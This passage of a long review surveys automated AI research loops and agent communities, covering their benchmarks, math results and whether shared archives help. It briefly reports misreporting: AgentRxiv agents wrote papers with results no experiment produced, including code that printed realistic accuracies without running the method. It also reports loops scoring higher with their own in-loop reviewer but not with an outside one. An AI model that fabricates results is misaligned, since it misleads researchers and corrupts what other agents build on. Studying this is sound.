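Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically choosing a model's design and settings. He replied that, unlike those methods, his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The criticism still has some force. Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* summarises a test in which autoresearch and two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, worked on a task that had taken people months. They mostly adjusted settings and recovered only 9.3% of the human progress.

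People trying to improve the same kind of fixed score have sometimes produced results that matter elsewhere. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half between May 2024 and March 2026. One of them invented Muon, a new way of updating a network during training, which companies later used to train far larger models such as Kimi K2.

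### DeepScientist and its memory of failures

Autoresearch tries the next promising edit, which works when an experiment lasts five minutes. When experiments are slower, a system has to be more selective. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats research as *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding the best option when each test takes a lot of time or resources. The method uses a *surrogate model* to quickly estimate how good untested options are. It then tests either an option with a high estimate or one whose estimate is very uncertain.

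DeepScientist records everything in a *findings memory* with three levels. An untested idea enters at the lowest level, moves up once an agent has tested it, and moves up again if it beats the best method so far. Failed ideas stay in the memory so that the system can take them into account when it proposes new ones.

The surrogate model is a language model that has read the memory. It rates each new idea from 0 to 100 for usefulness (vᵤ), quality (v_q) and exploration value (vₑ), meaning how much the system could learn by trying it. The system tests the idea with the highest total

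wᵤvᵤ + w_q v_q + κvₑ,

where the weights wᵤ and w_q set the importance of the first two ratings and κ determines how adventurous the search is. Suppose both weights are 1. A safe idea with ratings of 80, 70 and 20 competes with a stranger one rated 60, 60 and 70. If κ is 1, the strange idea wins by 190 to 170. If κ is 0.2, the safe idea wins by 154 to 134. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the exploration term comes from a statistical measure of uncertainty. Here it is a language model's opinion, so the mathematics offers less of a guarantee than the name suggests.

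The researchers gave DeepScientist three published methods to improve and ran it for up to a month on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). The accuracy figures in the table are for the part of the test where it gained most.

| Task | Ideas | Tested | Advances | Best earlier method | DeepScientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 0.800 | 0.863 |
| Finding which agent in a team caused a failure | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 16.7% correct | 47.5% correct |
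| Generating text faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 190.3 tokens per second | 193.9 tokens per second |

The score for text detection is the chance that a detector rates a random AI-written text as more suspicious than a random human-written one. A *token* is a word or word fragment.

Only 21 of about 1,100 tested ideas (2%) succeeded. When Weng and colleagues instead tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task, almost none succeeded. At a 2% success rate, about six would have, so the ratings do seem to help pick better ideas. Experts who examined 300 failures found that about 60% came from programming errors, many of which newer models would probably avoid.

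Text detection offers the best evidence of cumulative progress. In two weeks, DeepScientist produced three methods, each better than the last. T-Detect replaced a statistical assumption in an existing detector with one less sensitive to extreme values. TDT then treated the text as a signal and looked for places where it changes, and PA-Detect refined that analysis. Weng and colleagues describe each success as the starting point for finding the next limitation. They did not test whether DeepScientist could have found PA-Detect without T-Detect, so the evidence that the later methods depended on the earlier ones is only suggestive.

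Human reviewers' ratings did not rise steadily as the detection scores did, which suggests that a method can improve on the chosen measure without being better research. Three reviewers gave the paper on T-Detect an average of 5.0 out of 10, the one on TDT 5.7 and the one on PA-Detect 4.3, although PA-Detect had the best detection score.

The system also made more advances when it had more GPUs. In a one-week test, it made one advance with four GPUs, four with eight and eleven with sixteen. Weng and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the shared memory, but they did not run sixteen GPUs without it, so the extra attempts alone might explain the increase. Three human experts supervised the main runs and filtered out false results, so the record contains fewer of them than the agents alone would have left.

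### Eighty-six improvements, side by side

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on many more problems. The system starts from a paper accepted at a leading machine learning conference. It lists the weaknesses of the paper's method, proposes ways to overcome them and tests the most novel proposals, first on part of the benchmark and then on all of it. Later rounds draw on earlier successes and failures, and add some untried ideas from the original list to keep the search broad. The system then runs ablations, writes a paper and revises it by running more experiments in response to an automated reviewer.

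The loop beat the published results on 86 of 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2% and the median 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. In 2024, it would have been hard to imagine The AI Scientist succeeding this often. A loop with current models can now routinely improve on recent human work, at least where a benchmark exists.

Within a run, later ideas build on earlier ones. In one run, ScientistTwo started from Engram, a method for making a language model forget selected information, and developed a version that raised the overall score from 0.705 to 0.897. After an automated reviewer judged this insufficient, the system revised the idea and reached 0.916. Across the problems used for the ablations, gains also shrank after the first rounds.

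Each of the 86 successes is a single step from a different human paper. No run uses the results of another, although Nam and colleagues write that progress in AI is "inherently cumulative". A second step would be fairly easy, because the system takes a paper and working code as input and produces the same as output. Feeding the 86 new papers back in would show whether a second generation improves on the first and whether the gains run out after two or three generations.

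The automated reviews illustrate why the choice of score matters. After a second round of revision, the reviewer that the system used for feedback accepted 93.9% of the papers, up from 79.6%. A different reviewer, outside the loop, accepted 69.4%, down from 73.5%. The drop is only two papers out of 49, but this reviewer's results give no sign that the second round made the papers better.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

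In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean provides a score that is much harder to game. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but they don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof.

AI systems now solve major open problems with such support. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of results from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems. Of these, 63% are full solutions and 27% solve special cases. Most are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

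*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate solution even slightly better than those from standard methods is as hard as a whole class of notoriously difficult problems. The collection also includes a method for multiplying very large matrices that is much faster in theory, taking time that grows roughly as n^2.25 for matrices with n rows.

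AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method was probably not a step toward that result. When it is applied repeatedly to multiply n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.79, because log₄ 48 ≈ 2.79. Human theorists had already reached about n^2.37 by other methods.

The October results mostly seem to come from separate attempts at separate problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained most of them with a single prompt to a single agent. Such an agent can use everything in the published literature, but presumably not the proofs that other agents are writing at the same time. There may be exceptions, since the collection groups its papers into families, and papers within a family may share arguments. In theoretical computer science, for example, 73 papers form 40 families.

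There is some evidence that AI results have led to further work. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The result entered the ordinary literature, where anyone could use it, and by August it had "already inspired further developments" in mathematics and computer science, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

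The Unique Games Conjecture is an even clearer case, though the results that depend on it came first. For more than two decades, researchers had proved theorems of the form "if the conjecture is true, then this problem is hard". The AI proof of the conjecture made all of these theorems unconditional at once, but human mathematicians had already connected the conjecture to those problems.

Formal proofs would also make a safer archive than papers. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, and 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. An agent that relied on a withdrawn proof would carry the mistake into every result it derived from that proof. A proof that Lean has accepted can be used as a step in the next one without anyone rereading it.

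### Is a solved problem the goal?

A proof that nobody has to read may still lack the understanding that mathematicians most want from it. Harris (2026), a mathematician at Columbia University, writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is "to expand human understanding". He says that optimists and pessimists about AI both worry that publicity about its achievements gives a distorted picture of the aims of mathematics. He also co-wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematical research and which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed.

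If understanding is the goal, a solved problem is only a proxy for it, so Goodhart's law applies. In the past, a person who solved a famous problem usually had to develop new ideas and explain them to others, so a solution was a good sign of new understanding. If a machine can produce the solution without the explanation, solving the problem is no longer a good sign of new understanding.

The first reactions to the Unique Games proof give this some support. The day after the proof's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the text felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She found much of it unclear, with many unexplained references to earlier work.

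There is a reasonable case that a proof has value even before people understand it. Moshkovitz also said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, which people can learn from once they have worked through it. Understanding often comes after a first, ugly proof, and it is easier to look for a good explanation of something known to be true. Even a proof that nobody understands can save others from spending years trying to prove the opposite. If the aim is to find out what is true, or which algorithms can exist, the answer has value by itself.

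The disagreement is partly about which observer to consider, as it is in the definition of open-endedness. A sequence of proofs might be learnable for a later AI model, which could use every lemma, but hardly learnable for a human mathematician. A loop that produced such proofs could make cumulative progress by its own measure while human mathematics gained little beyond a list of true statements. The outcome depends partly on whether designers reward clear explanations, which a proof checker cannot score.

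### What the score leaves to people

With a reliable score, a loop can discard failed attempts without a person having to judge each one. Autoresearch discarded about 97% of its edits this way. DeepScientist advanced an idea only if it beat the existing method's score, and about 98% of those tested did not, although three experts also checked the outputs for false results. A reliable score also helps keep bad results from becoming the basis for the next attempt. Karpathy draws the broad conclusion that a swarm of agents can work on "*any* metric you care about" if it is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

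Finding that metric is much of the difficulty. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the score until it led to valid solutions. In the electricity example, the operators might mainly need to know about the few evenings when the town could run out of power. A score based on average error would still reward a loop for small gains on ordinary days, and more searching would not reveal that the score was the wrong one.

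People also decide which problems are worth attempting. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made mathematical discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them. Newer systems take over some of the smaller decisions. DeepScientist and ScientistTwo, for example, look for the weaknesses of a method and choose which to address, but their developers picked the methods and the benchmarks. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, likewise found that AI was strongest on structured tasks with external checks and much weaker where a task required novelty or scientific judgement.

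The supply of good problems is large, so it may not limit the loops soon. OpenAI's model left more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems without a published result, and every conference adds new methods to improve. But human researchers created that supply, often because one result made them curious about something else. A loop can use up problems faster than before without adding new ones, and none of the scores used so far measures whether a new problem is worth solving.

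## Do agents progress faster when they share results?

Most of the loops described so far made little use of each other's work. ScientistTwo improved on 86 human papers without reading any of its own, and OpenAI's model mostly attempted its problems separately. A shared archive might let agents avoid repeating work and build on partial results, but it might also send them all in the same wrong direction. Since 2025, a few groups have tested this by running the same agents with and without access to each other's results.

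### Forty papers in a row

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built *AgentRxiv*, a preprint server for agents, similar to the sites where scientists post papers before peer review. Its users are "laboratories", teams of language-model agents that read the literature, plan an experiment, write and run the code, and upload a paper. Other laboratories can find and read the paper immediately.

In the main experiment, the agents in one laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row. Schmidgall and Moor asked them to make GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, more accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by changing the prompts and the way the model reasons. They did not suggest specific methods. Before each project, the agents read five of their own earlier papers and five by humans. GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems at the start, and the best result rose to 78.2% in small steps, such as from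 72.2% to 72.8%. Some papers clearly build on earlier ones. For example, "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2" is a revision of "Meta-Mirror Prompting".

The small steps prove little. If a method's true accuracy is p, its score on n questions has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a score of 75% on 500 questions is about 1.9 percentage points. A step of 0.6 points is only three questions. The full 8-point gain is harder to dismiss as noise, since it amounts to 40 questions and is nearly three times the standard error of a difference between two such scores.

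But the laboratory also picked its best method using the same 500 questions, which favours methods that scored well by chance. If all 40 methods had a true accuracy of 73% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 77.3% on average. The real effect is smaller, because all the methods answer the same questions and many of their errors coincide, but it could still account for a good part of the rise.

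The control run is therefore more informative than the rise itself, because it had the same advantage from selection. Schmidgall and Moor repeated the experiment without giving the agents access to papers that agents had written earlier, though they could still read human ones. The best accuracy stalled at 73.4% to 73.8%, with little improvement after about ten papers. Three more runs with access averaged 77.4%, so the first result was not due to chance. The archive seems to have added about four points, or half of the gain, and the agents achieved the other half without it. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a loop that writes papers benefits from its earlier ones, and AgentRxiv passes it on this task.

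The evidence on validity is more mixed. The winning method, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, also raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on tests that the laboratory had not used. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions and from 63.1% to 70.8% on a broad test of reasoning, but only from 36.4% to 38.9% on graduate-level science questions. Averaged over five language models, the gain on MATH-500 itself was only one point. The method also needs more computation than the single-answer baseline because it follows several lines of reasoning for each question. Schmidgall and Moor consider the better discoveries mostly variations on existing algorithms.

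Three laboratories then ran at once, each with access to the others' papers. The best method reached 79.8%, but the three laboratories together wrote 120 papers instead of 40 and cost $280 instead of $92. Averages are a fairer comparison. The three connected laboratories averaged 78.7%, and the three additional separate runs, also with 40 papers each, averaged 77.4%. A laboratory's access to its own past work seems to have mattered more than sharing between laboratories, although three runs on each side are too few to rule out chance.

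Sharing brought good results sooner. The connected laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. But if that means seven papers per laboratory, they had written about 21 in total, so sharing saved time without much reducing the number of papers needed.

Some papers also reported results that no experiment had produced. In some cases the code printed realistic accuracies without running the method. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before they counted any accuracy, but agents read earlier papers without the benefit of that check.

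### From 593 spheres to 604

All the agents in AgentRxiv came from one research team, whereas EinsteinArena, which opened in March 2026, accepts anyone's agents. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes it as a platform for agents to compete and collaborate on open mathematical problems. Every problem has a verifier that agents can download, a leaderboard of the best solutions, and a forum where agents discuss methods and failed attempts.

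By May, agents had improved on the listed record for 11 of the 15 problems. Most of those earlier records came from AlphaEvolve, and some of the gains are minute, such as a rise in a total of circle sizes from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. One of the 11 hardly counts as a record, because the agents raised a lower bound from 0.921 to 0.995 for a quantity that the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, shows to be exactly 1. Bianchi and colleagues note that people already had much better solutions to this problem.

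The best result concerns the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions the exact number is unknown, and the record stood at 582 for about 40 years before a human mathematician raised it to 592 and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593. On EinsteinArena, agents submitted arrangements of 594 spheres, and the verifier added up how much the spheres overlapped. An arrangement is valid only if the total is exactly zero, but agents can also use the total to see whether they are getting closer.

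| Who | What they added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CHRONOS | Small improvements to early submissions | Still far from valid |
| Gradient | A different kind of arrangement, which several agents then refined | Overlap of 0.156 |
| alpha_omega_agents | A new arrangement unlike the earlier ones | Overlap of 0.0119 |
| CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and KawaiiCorgi | Refinements of that arrangement | Overlap many orders of magnitude smaller |
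| KawaiiCorgi | Rounding to an exact solution | 594 spheres, no overlap |
| Agents directed by Bianchi and colleagues | More spheres, then a new construction | 604 spheres |

alpha_omega_agents made its leap on 8 April, according to Together AI, where Bianchi and Kwon work. KawaiiCorgi started from that public arrangement and replaced the official score with a smoother formula that was easier to minimise. This reduced the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent then found that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole, and rounding them produced an exact arrangement. The platform's operators had to improve the verifier because ordinary computer arithmetic was not precise enough to tell a valid arrangement from a nearly valid one.

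The last stage was less spontaneous because Bianchi and colleagues had agents continue from the 594-sphere result. The agents reached 600 fairly easily with the rounding technique. One agent then compared the arrangements for 594 to 600 spheres and found that they all contained the same 496 spheres. It kept those and looked for the rest outside the whole-number patterns used until then. Adding 108 spheres whose coordinates involve √2 brought the total to 604.

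This is strong evidence of descent, at least for the main steps. KawaiiCorgi used another agent's arrangement, and the larger arrangements used KawaiiCorgi's technique. For the smaller steps, Bianchi and colleagues inferred who had built on whom from the submissions. They described each one by 140 features and calculated the similarity of two submissions as

s = e^(−d/C),

where d is the distance between their features and C is the median distance over all pairs. An earlier submission by a different agent could count as a parent if s was at least 0.48, a threshold they chose by hand. Two submissions meet it if they are less than about 73% as far apart as a typical pair. That is a loose criterion, and agents could also reach similar arrangements independently.

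Agents took turns in a similar way on another problem on the platform. The goal is to find a function with certain overlap properties, which agents approximate with a long series of steps. The best known solutions used 50,000 steps. Together-AI doubled that number, four other agents refined the result, and one of them, ClaudeExplorer, then switched to 400,000 steps and reached the best score. In *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026), one human participant describes working on this problem with a team of agents for several days. EinsteinArena does not require people to disclose that they operate an agent, so it is hard to say how much of the exchange was autonomous.

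EinsteinArena also has no control group in which the same agents had the same amount of computation but no leaderboard or forum, so the advantage of sharing remains unmeasured. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) credits the platform with the bound of 604 and reports that another multi-agent system, the Station, later found exact 604-sphere arrangements and theorems about their structure. It also reports new bounds of its own in 19 dimensions.

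### Teams and isolated agents

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, included a control group. Their system has three agents that analyse results and propose experiments, and six that run them. All nine can see the best program so far, every result and a list of dead ends. They criticise proposals before using compute on them, and form new teams when progress stalls.

One task was Karpathy's autoresearch problem, which is scored by the number of bits a small language model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. AutoScientists lowered the score from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single autoresearch agent needed 65. Gao and colleagues then started both systems from a program that AutoScientists had already improved. AutoScientists accepted seven further improvements in 93 experiments, although one of these was a new measurement of the starting program.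 The single agent found none in 100 experiments. It had received the same list of dead ends, but that was not enough for it to find an improvement.

These comparisons change several things at once, including the number of agents. Gao and colleagues ran a more specific test, in which they removed parts of the system but kept the same underlying coding agent and starting program. The table shows one version in which agents could see but not comment on each other's results, and another in which each agent worked alone.

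| Task | Isolated agents | Shared results, no comments | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which drugs interfere with heart rhythm | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how strongly drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9777 |

The full AutoScientists system did best on every task, but its lead varied widely. Isolating the agents greatly worsened results on the cell-communication task but made little difference on the heart-rhythm task. On the language-model task, isolated agents achieved about 72% of the full system's improvement. In two of the four tasks, sharing results without comments was even worse than isolation. This may be because agents follow a misleading result more readily when nobody has criticised it. The difference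 could also be due to chance, since each version has only one score per task. All versions had the same compute for experiments, but AutoScientists used more language-model tokens than the single agent, so these results do not show that teams are cheaper to run.

Cancer data provide a different kind of test because no script can score the findings. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 agents data on genes, proteins and patient survival for three types of cancer, and asked for new, well-supported findings without specifying a question. In each of 40 rounds, every agent wrote a report, other agents reviewed the reports, and the best half entered a shared archive. Agents could search the archive, invite each other to collaborate and build a public record of accepted papers and citations.

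The control agents had the same budget but could use only their own earlier work. An expert rated the 25 highest-ranked findings from each group for novelty and quality, and the connected agents' findings scored higher on both. Almost half of the control agents' findings were near-duplicates, so Liu and colleagues had to filter them to get 25 different ones. The connected agents' top 25 contained no duplicates and involved a wider range of genes.

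In one case, an agent extended another's finding about a form of cell death in kidney cancer to more genes. Human researchers later published part of the same result independently, and the agents had not retrieved their paper. This is a promising example of one finding building on another, but the ratings are one person's judgement and nobody tested the findings in a laboratory. The control lacked the archive, the collaboration and the public records, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

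In both of these systems, the agents' language model stays the same. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) instead had small language models learn from each other, to imitate how people in a culture build on what others have learned. In this system, POLIS, four models attempt newly generated problems. A solution passes only if every other model accepts it. The models then choose the clearest of the accepted solutions for a shared memory, and each model trains on that memory.

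Zhuang tested the models on mathematics and science questions and removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models before training | 41.5% |
| Full POLIS system | 54.8% |
| No shared memory | 49.6% |
| No training on the shared solutions | 45.5% |
| No checking by other models | 37.8% |

Without the checks, the models ended up worse than when they started. Removing the shared memory did much less harm. Sharing unchecked work can therefore make a group of agents worse, at least when the agents are trained on what they read. POLIS is still far from a research community, because its models practised on problems with definite answers and the tests measured how well they solved such problems, not whether they discovered anything.

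### When a community shares too much

Even accurate results can mislead a group if everyone sees them too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in 2007 with a simple model in which scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that could be better or worse. In each round they use the method they think is better, see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs. If everyone gives up on the new method, nobody produces more evidence about it, and the community stays with the old one forever.

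Suppose three agents are testing a new method against an old one that works 50% of the time. The new method works 60% of the time, but the agents know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Each agent starts with some confidence that the rate is 60% and tries the new method ten times. Each success multiplies the odds that the rate is 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Together, the agents get only 12 successes in 30 attempts. The chance of getting 12 or fewer is about 2%.

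| Agent | Confidence at the start | Successes in ten attempts | Confidence if everyone shares | Confidence if agents form a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 3 | 12% | 12% |
| Second | 70% | 4 | 17% | 17% |
| Third | 80% | 5 | 26% | 64% |

If everyone shares, all three agents' confidence in the new method drops below 50%, and they abandon it for good even though it is better. If the agents are arranged in a line, the third agent sees only its own results and the second agent's, so its confidence stays above 50% and it keeps trying the new method. Suppose it now has two typical rounds, with six successes in each. The second agent sees these results, its confidence rises to 51%, and it starts trying the new method again. The first agent will then see new evidence from the second.

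Zollman found that sparsely connected communities reached the truth more often in this model, while fully connected ones reached a conclusion faster. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that fewer connections help only under some conditions, mainly when the community is small, each round provides little data and the two methods are hard to tell apart. Expensive AI experiments might well meet these conditions, though five-minute training runs that anyone can repeat are less likely to.

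Fewer connections can also help when a good solution has to combine different ideas. In an experiment published in 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups of people to develop a virtual remedy by combining ingredients. The best remedies needed products from separate lines of development. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead, so the groups lost the variety they needed. Partly connected groups of the same size kept more varied solutions and sometimes combined them into complex remedies that no fully connected group produced. They still needed some contact to combine their solutions.

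This seems to conflict with the cancer study, in which connected agents explored more widely than isolated ones. The results probably differ because the agents start differently. Zollman's scientists begin with different beliefs, and people in an experiment bring different habits. Copies of one language model tend to have the same first idea, so isolating them does not make them diverse. An archive at least lets them see which topics others have taken, and Liu and colleagues also rewarded originality in their reviews.

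Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in a project at the AI company Anthropic that an archive alone is not always enough. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they had nine Claude agents work in parallel on training a strong language model with labels from a weaker one. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of a properly trained strong model. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000. This was an in-loop score, since they could submit as often as they liked.

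Wen and colleagues compared agents that were each assigned a different research direction with agents that chose their own. The agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The agents with assigned directions kept a wider range of ideas, improved faster and ended with a higher score. This supports keeping ideas diverse among agents that share results. It doesn't establish whether the forum helped, since both groups used it.

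A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a similar arrangement of five agents with a forum and a leaderboard. The agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception. For all ten, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not used. Starting a run from a human expert's idea did not improve the results. So if assigned directions helped the earlier group, they may have done so because they differed from each other, not because people had chosen them well.

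### Grants, skeptics and incentives

Research City, the population of about ten thousand agents described earlier, deliberately slows sharing. Asaria and colleagues argue that communities which share everything immediately tend to settle on an answer too early, sometimes a wrong one. Their city therefore holds conferences at intervals, so labs can test different approaches before everyone sees which is ahead.

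It also decides what to fund before the work begins. Lead agents answer the mayor's calls with a proposal or a written argument against doing the work. Three judges score each proposal separately, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth its cost, and one on whether it is bold enough. Labs sent about 150 proposals over several calls, and a few tens received grants. The boldness judge's scores were about twelve points out of 100 lower than those of the other two. Asaria and colleagues don't know whether the proposals were timid or the judge was too strict.

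Some lead agents are *skeptics*, who apply for grants to repeat or refute other labs' work. They never exchange messages with the agents they check, and their lab loses no credit for a negative result. This gives the city a way to correct itself that most agent groups lack. The labs have made some use of it. One reported that its own prediction had failed, and another that neither of its two remedies for a demographic bias worked.

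The claimed 30% compute saving shows what such checks can and cannot establish. The lab that made the claim rebuilt the training process and ran both methods, growing a model and training one from scratch, three times. With the same total compute, the grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The lab then read the 30% saving off a curve relating compute to quality. Results varied far less between repeated runs than between the two methods, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. But repeating a run does not reveal a mistake in the set-up, and this lab's baseline differed considerably from an earlier lab's because it had assembled its training text anew. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree with it. When Asaria and colleagues described the project, no outside researchers had reviewed any of the papers, so only agents had judged the disagreement.

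Grants can also create extra work. One small call attracted almost a hundred proposals, because writing one takes an agent very little effort. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications or limiting the number per lab, but have not yet chosen a solution.

In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this kind in a simulation. Language models play researchers who choose topics, submit papers, review each other's work and compete for grants over ten simulated years. The models do no research themselves, so when one submits a paper, the simulation uses a real human paper on the chosen topic. This let Jin and colleagues study the effects of incentives without relying on invented findings, but the results don't show whether agents would make better discoveries.

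Doubling the number of papers that researchers could submit per project raised the number of accepted papers by 63–69% in worlds made up only of universities. When the supply of grants was fixed, it also reduced the share of the original researchers who were still active after ten years from 39% to 24%. Letting researchers resubmit rejected papers raised the number of reviews per person from about two to 6.6. A shared archive has the same reviewing problem if agents can add results faster than anyone can check them.

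The simulation also suggests that making agents bold can backfire. Jin and colleagues compared researchers who moved to distant topics (bold explorers), those who moved to nearby topics (cautious explorers) and those who stayed with what they knew. Reviewers accepted 29.8% of papers from bold explorers, 37.2% from cautious explorers and 39.2% from those who stayed. After ten years, 41% of bold explorers were still active, compared with about 53% of the others. Populations made up mostly of bold explorers started with the most varied research but became less diverse than populations of cautious explorers, because so many bold explorers ran out of money.

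## Why do long runs level off?

A single agent can also drift towards safe projects, even though it doesn't have to apply for grants. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows one agent through about a hundred experiments over ten weeks, long enough to show where its progress slowed and what restarted it.

### One agent, ten weeks

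The agent's task was to improve a vision transformer that classifies images. Vision transformers usually divide an image into patches and work out which patches are relevant to each other, but Safdar and Saadeldin allowed theirs to relate only its *channels*, the different features that it computes from the image. Most published advice concerns the usual design, so the agent could not simply copy a known method.

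In each experiment, the agent changed one thing, trained the network and compared its accuracy with that of the best version so far. It kept the change if accuracy had improved and otherwise restored the previous version. It recorded each change, the reason for it and the result in a log, which served as its memory between sessions.

The table covers the agent's work on three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet-1K has larger ones in 1,000 categories.

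| Stage | Experiments | Changes kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: basic structure | 6 | 4 | 69.7% to 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10: training settings and layout | 7 | 5 | 92.5% to 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10: further tuning | 29 | 6 | 94.1% to 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10: with access to the literature | 21 | 8 | 95.1% to 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | About a third | 81.3% to 83.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 18 | 2 | 77.7% to 77.9% |

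The first experiment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 percentage points, about 80% of the total gain. The agent had added a feedforward layer, a small network that processes the output of each attention step. Almost every transformer has one, and the agent only had to change a setting to add it. The large gain therefore reflects the weakness of the starting program at least as much as the quality of the idea.

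The 29 tuning experiments together added one point. Most of that came from one change, no longer blending training images with each other. The other five gains were 0.13 points or less, and the smallest was 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every successful experiment, so some of these gains may have been luck. The largest gain did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where blending images helped.

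People ended this plateau by giving the agent access to papers and code repositories, encouraging it to change the network's code, and telling it to cite a source for each idea or declare the idea its own. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and over the next 21 experiments the network's errors fell by about 30%. The agent's success rate stayed about the same, with 38% of its changes kept compared with 36% before, but it had started trying different kinds of changes.

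Safdar and Saadeldin stepped in again on CIFAR-100, pointed out a new plateau, and asked for structural changes. Before the ImageNet stage, they required bold ideas and listed five examples, and the agent tried versions of all five. After its best result there, the agent tried five variations on the same component, and all of them failed. During these attempts, it wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation.

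### The cost of keeping only improvements

Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this caution on the rule for keeping changes, which amounts to *greedy hill-climbing* and can leave a loop stuck at a local optimum. Such a loop cannot return to an older version, develop two designs side by side, or combine two ideas that failed separately.

The electricity loop from the first section could lose a good idea this way. Suppose its forecast error is 4.0%, and many households installed solar panels during the year. An agent adds cloud cover to the forecast, but clouds matter far more in December than in January, so one fixed correction fits badly and the error rises to 4.1%. The rule discards the change. Another agent adds the number of panels, which doesn't help without information about sunshine, so the rule discards that too. Together, the two changes would have lowered the error to 3.5%.

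The argument that the rule caused the plateau is stronger than the evidence for it. The rule stayed the same when the agent gained access to the literature, so a rule change cannot explain the recovery. The recovery shows that instructions and tools affected what the agent tried, but three of them changed at once, and Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects.

The agent also avoided risk in ways the rule does not explain. After a bold idea failed, it proposed several safe ones in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to well-known papers.

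All of this comes from one run of one agent on one problem. Another run might have found a different design or stalled at a different point, and no human researcher worked on the same problem with the same budget. Safdar and Saadeldin expect the same general pattern elsewhere: quick gains, a long plateau, and a recovery after people expand the agent's tools. They invite others to test this.

### Eight runs that stopped at different heights

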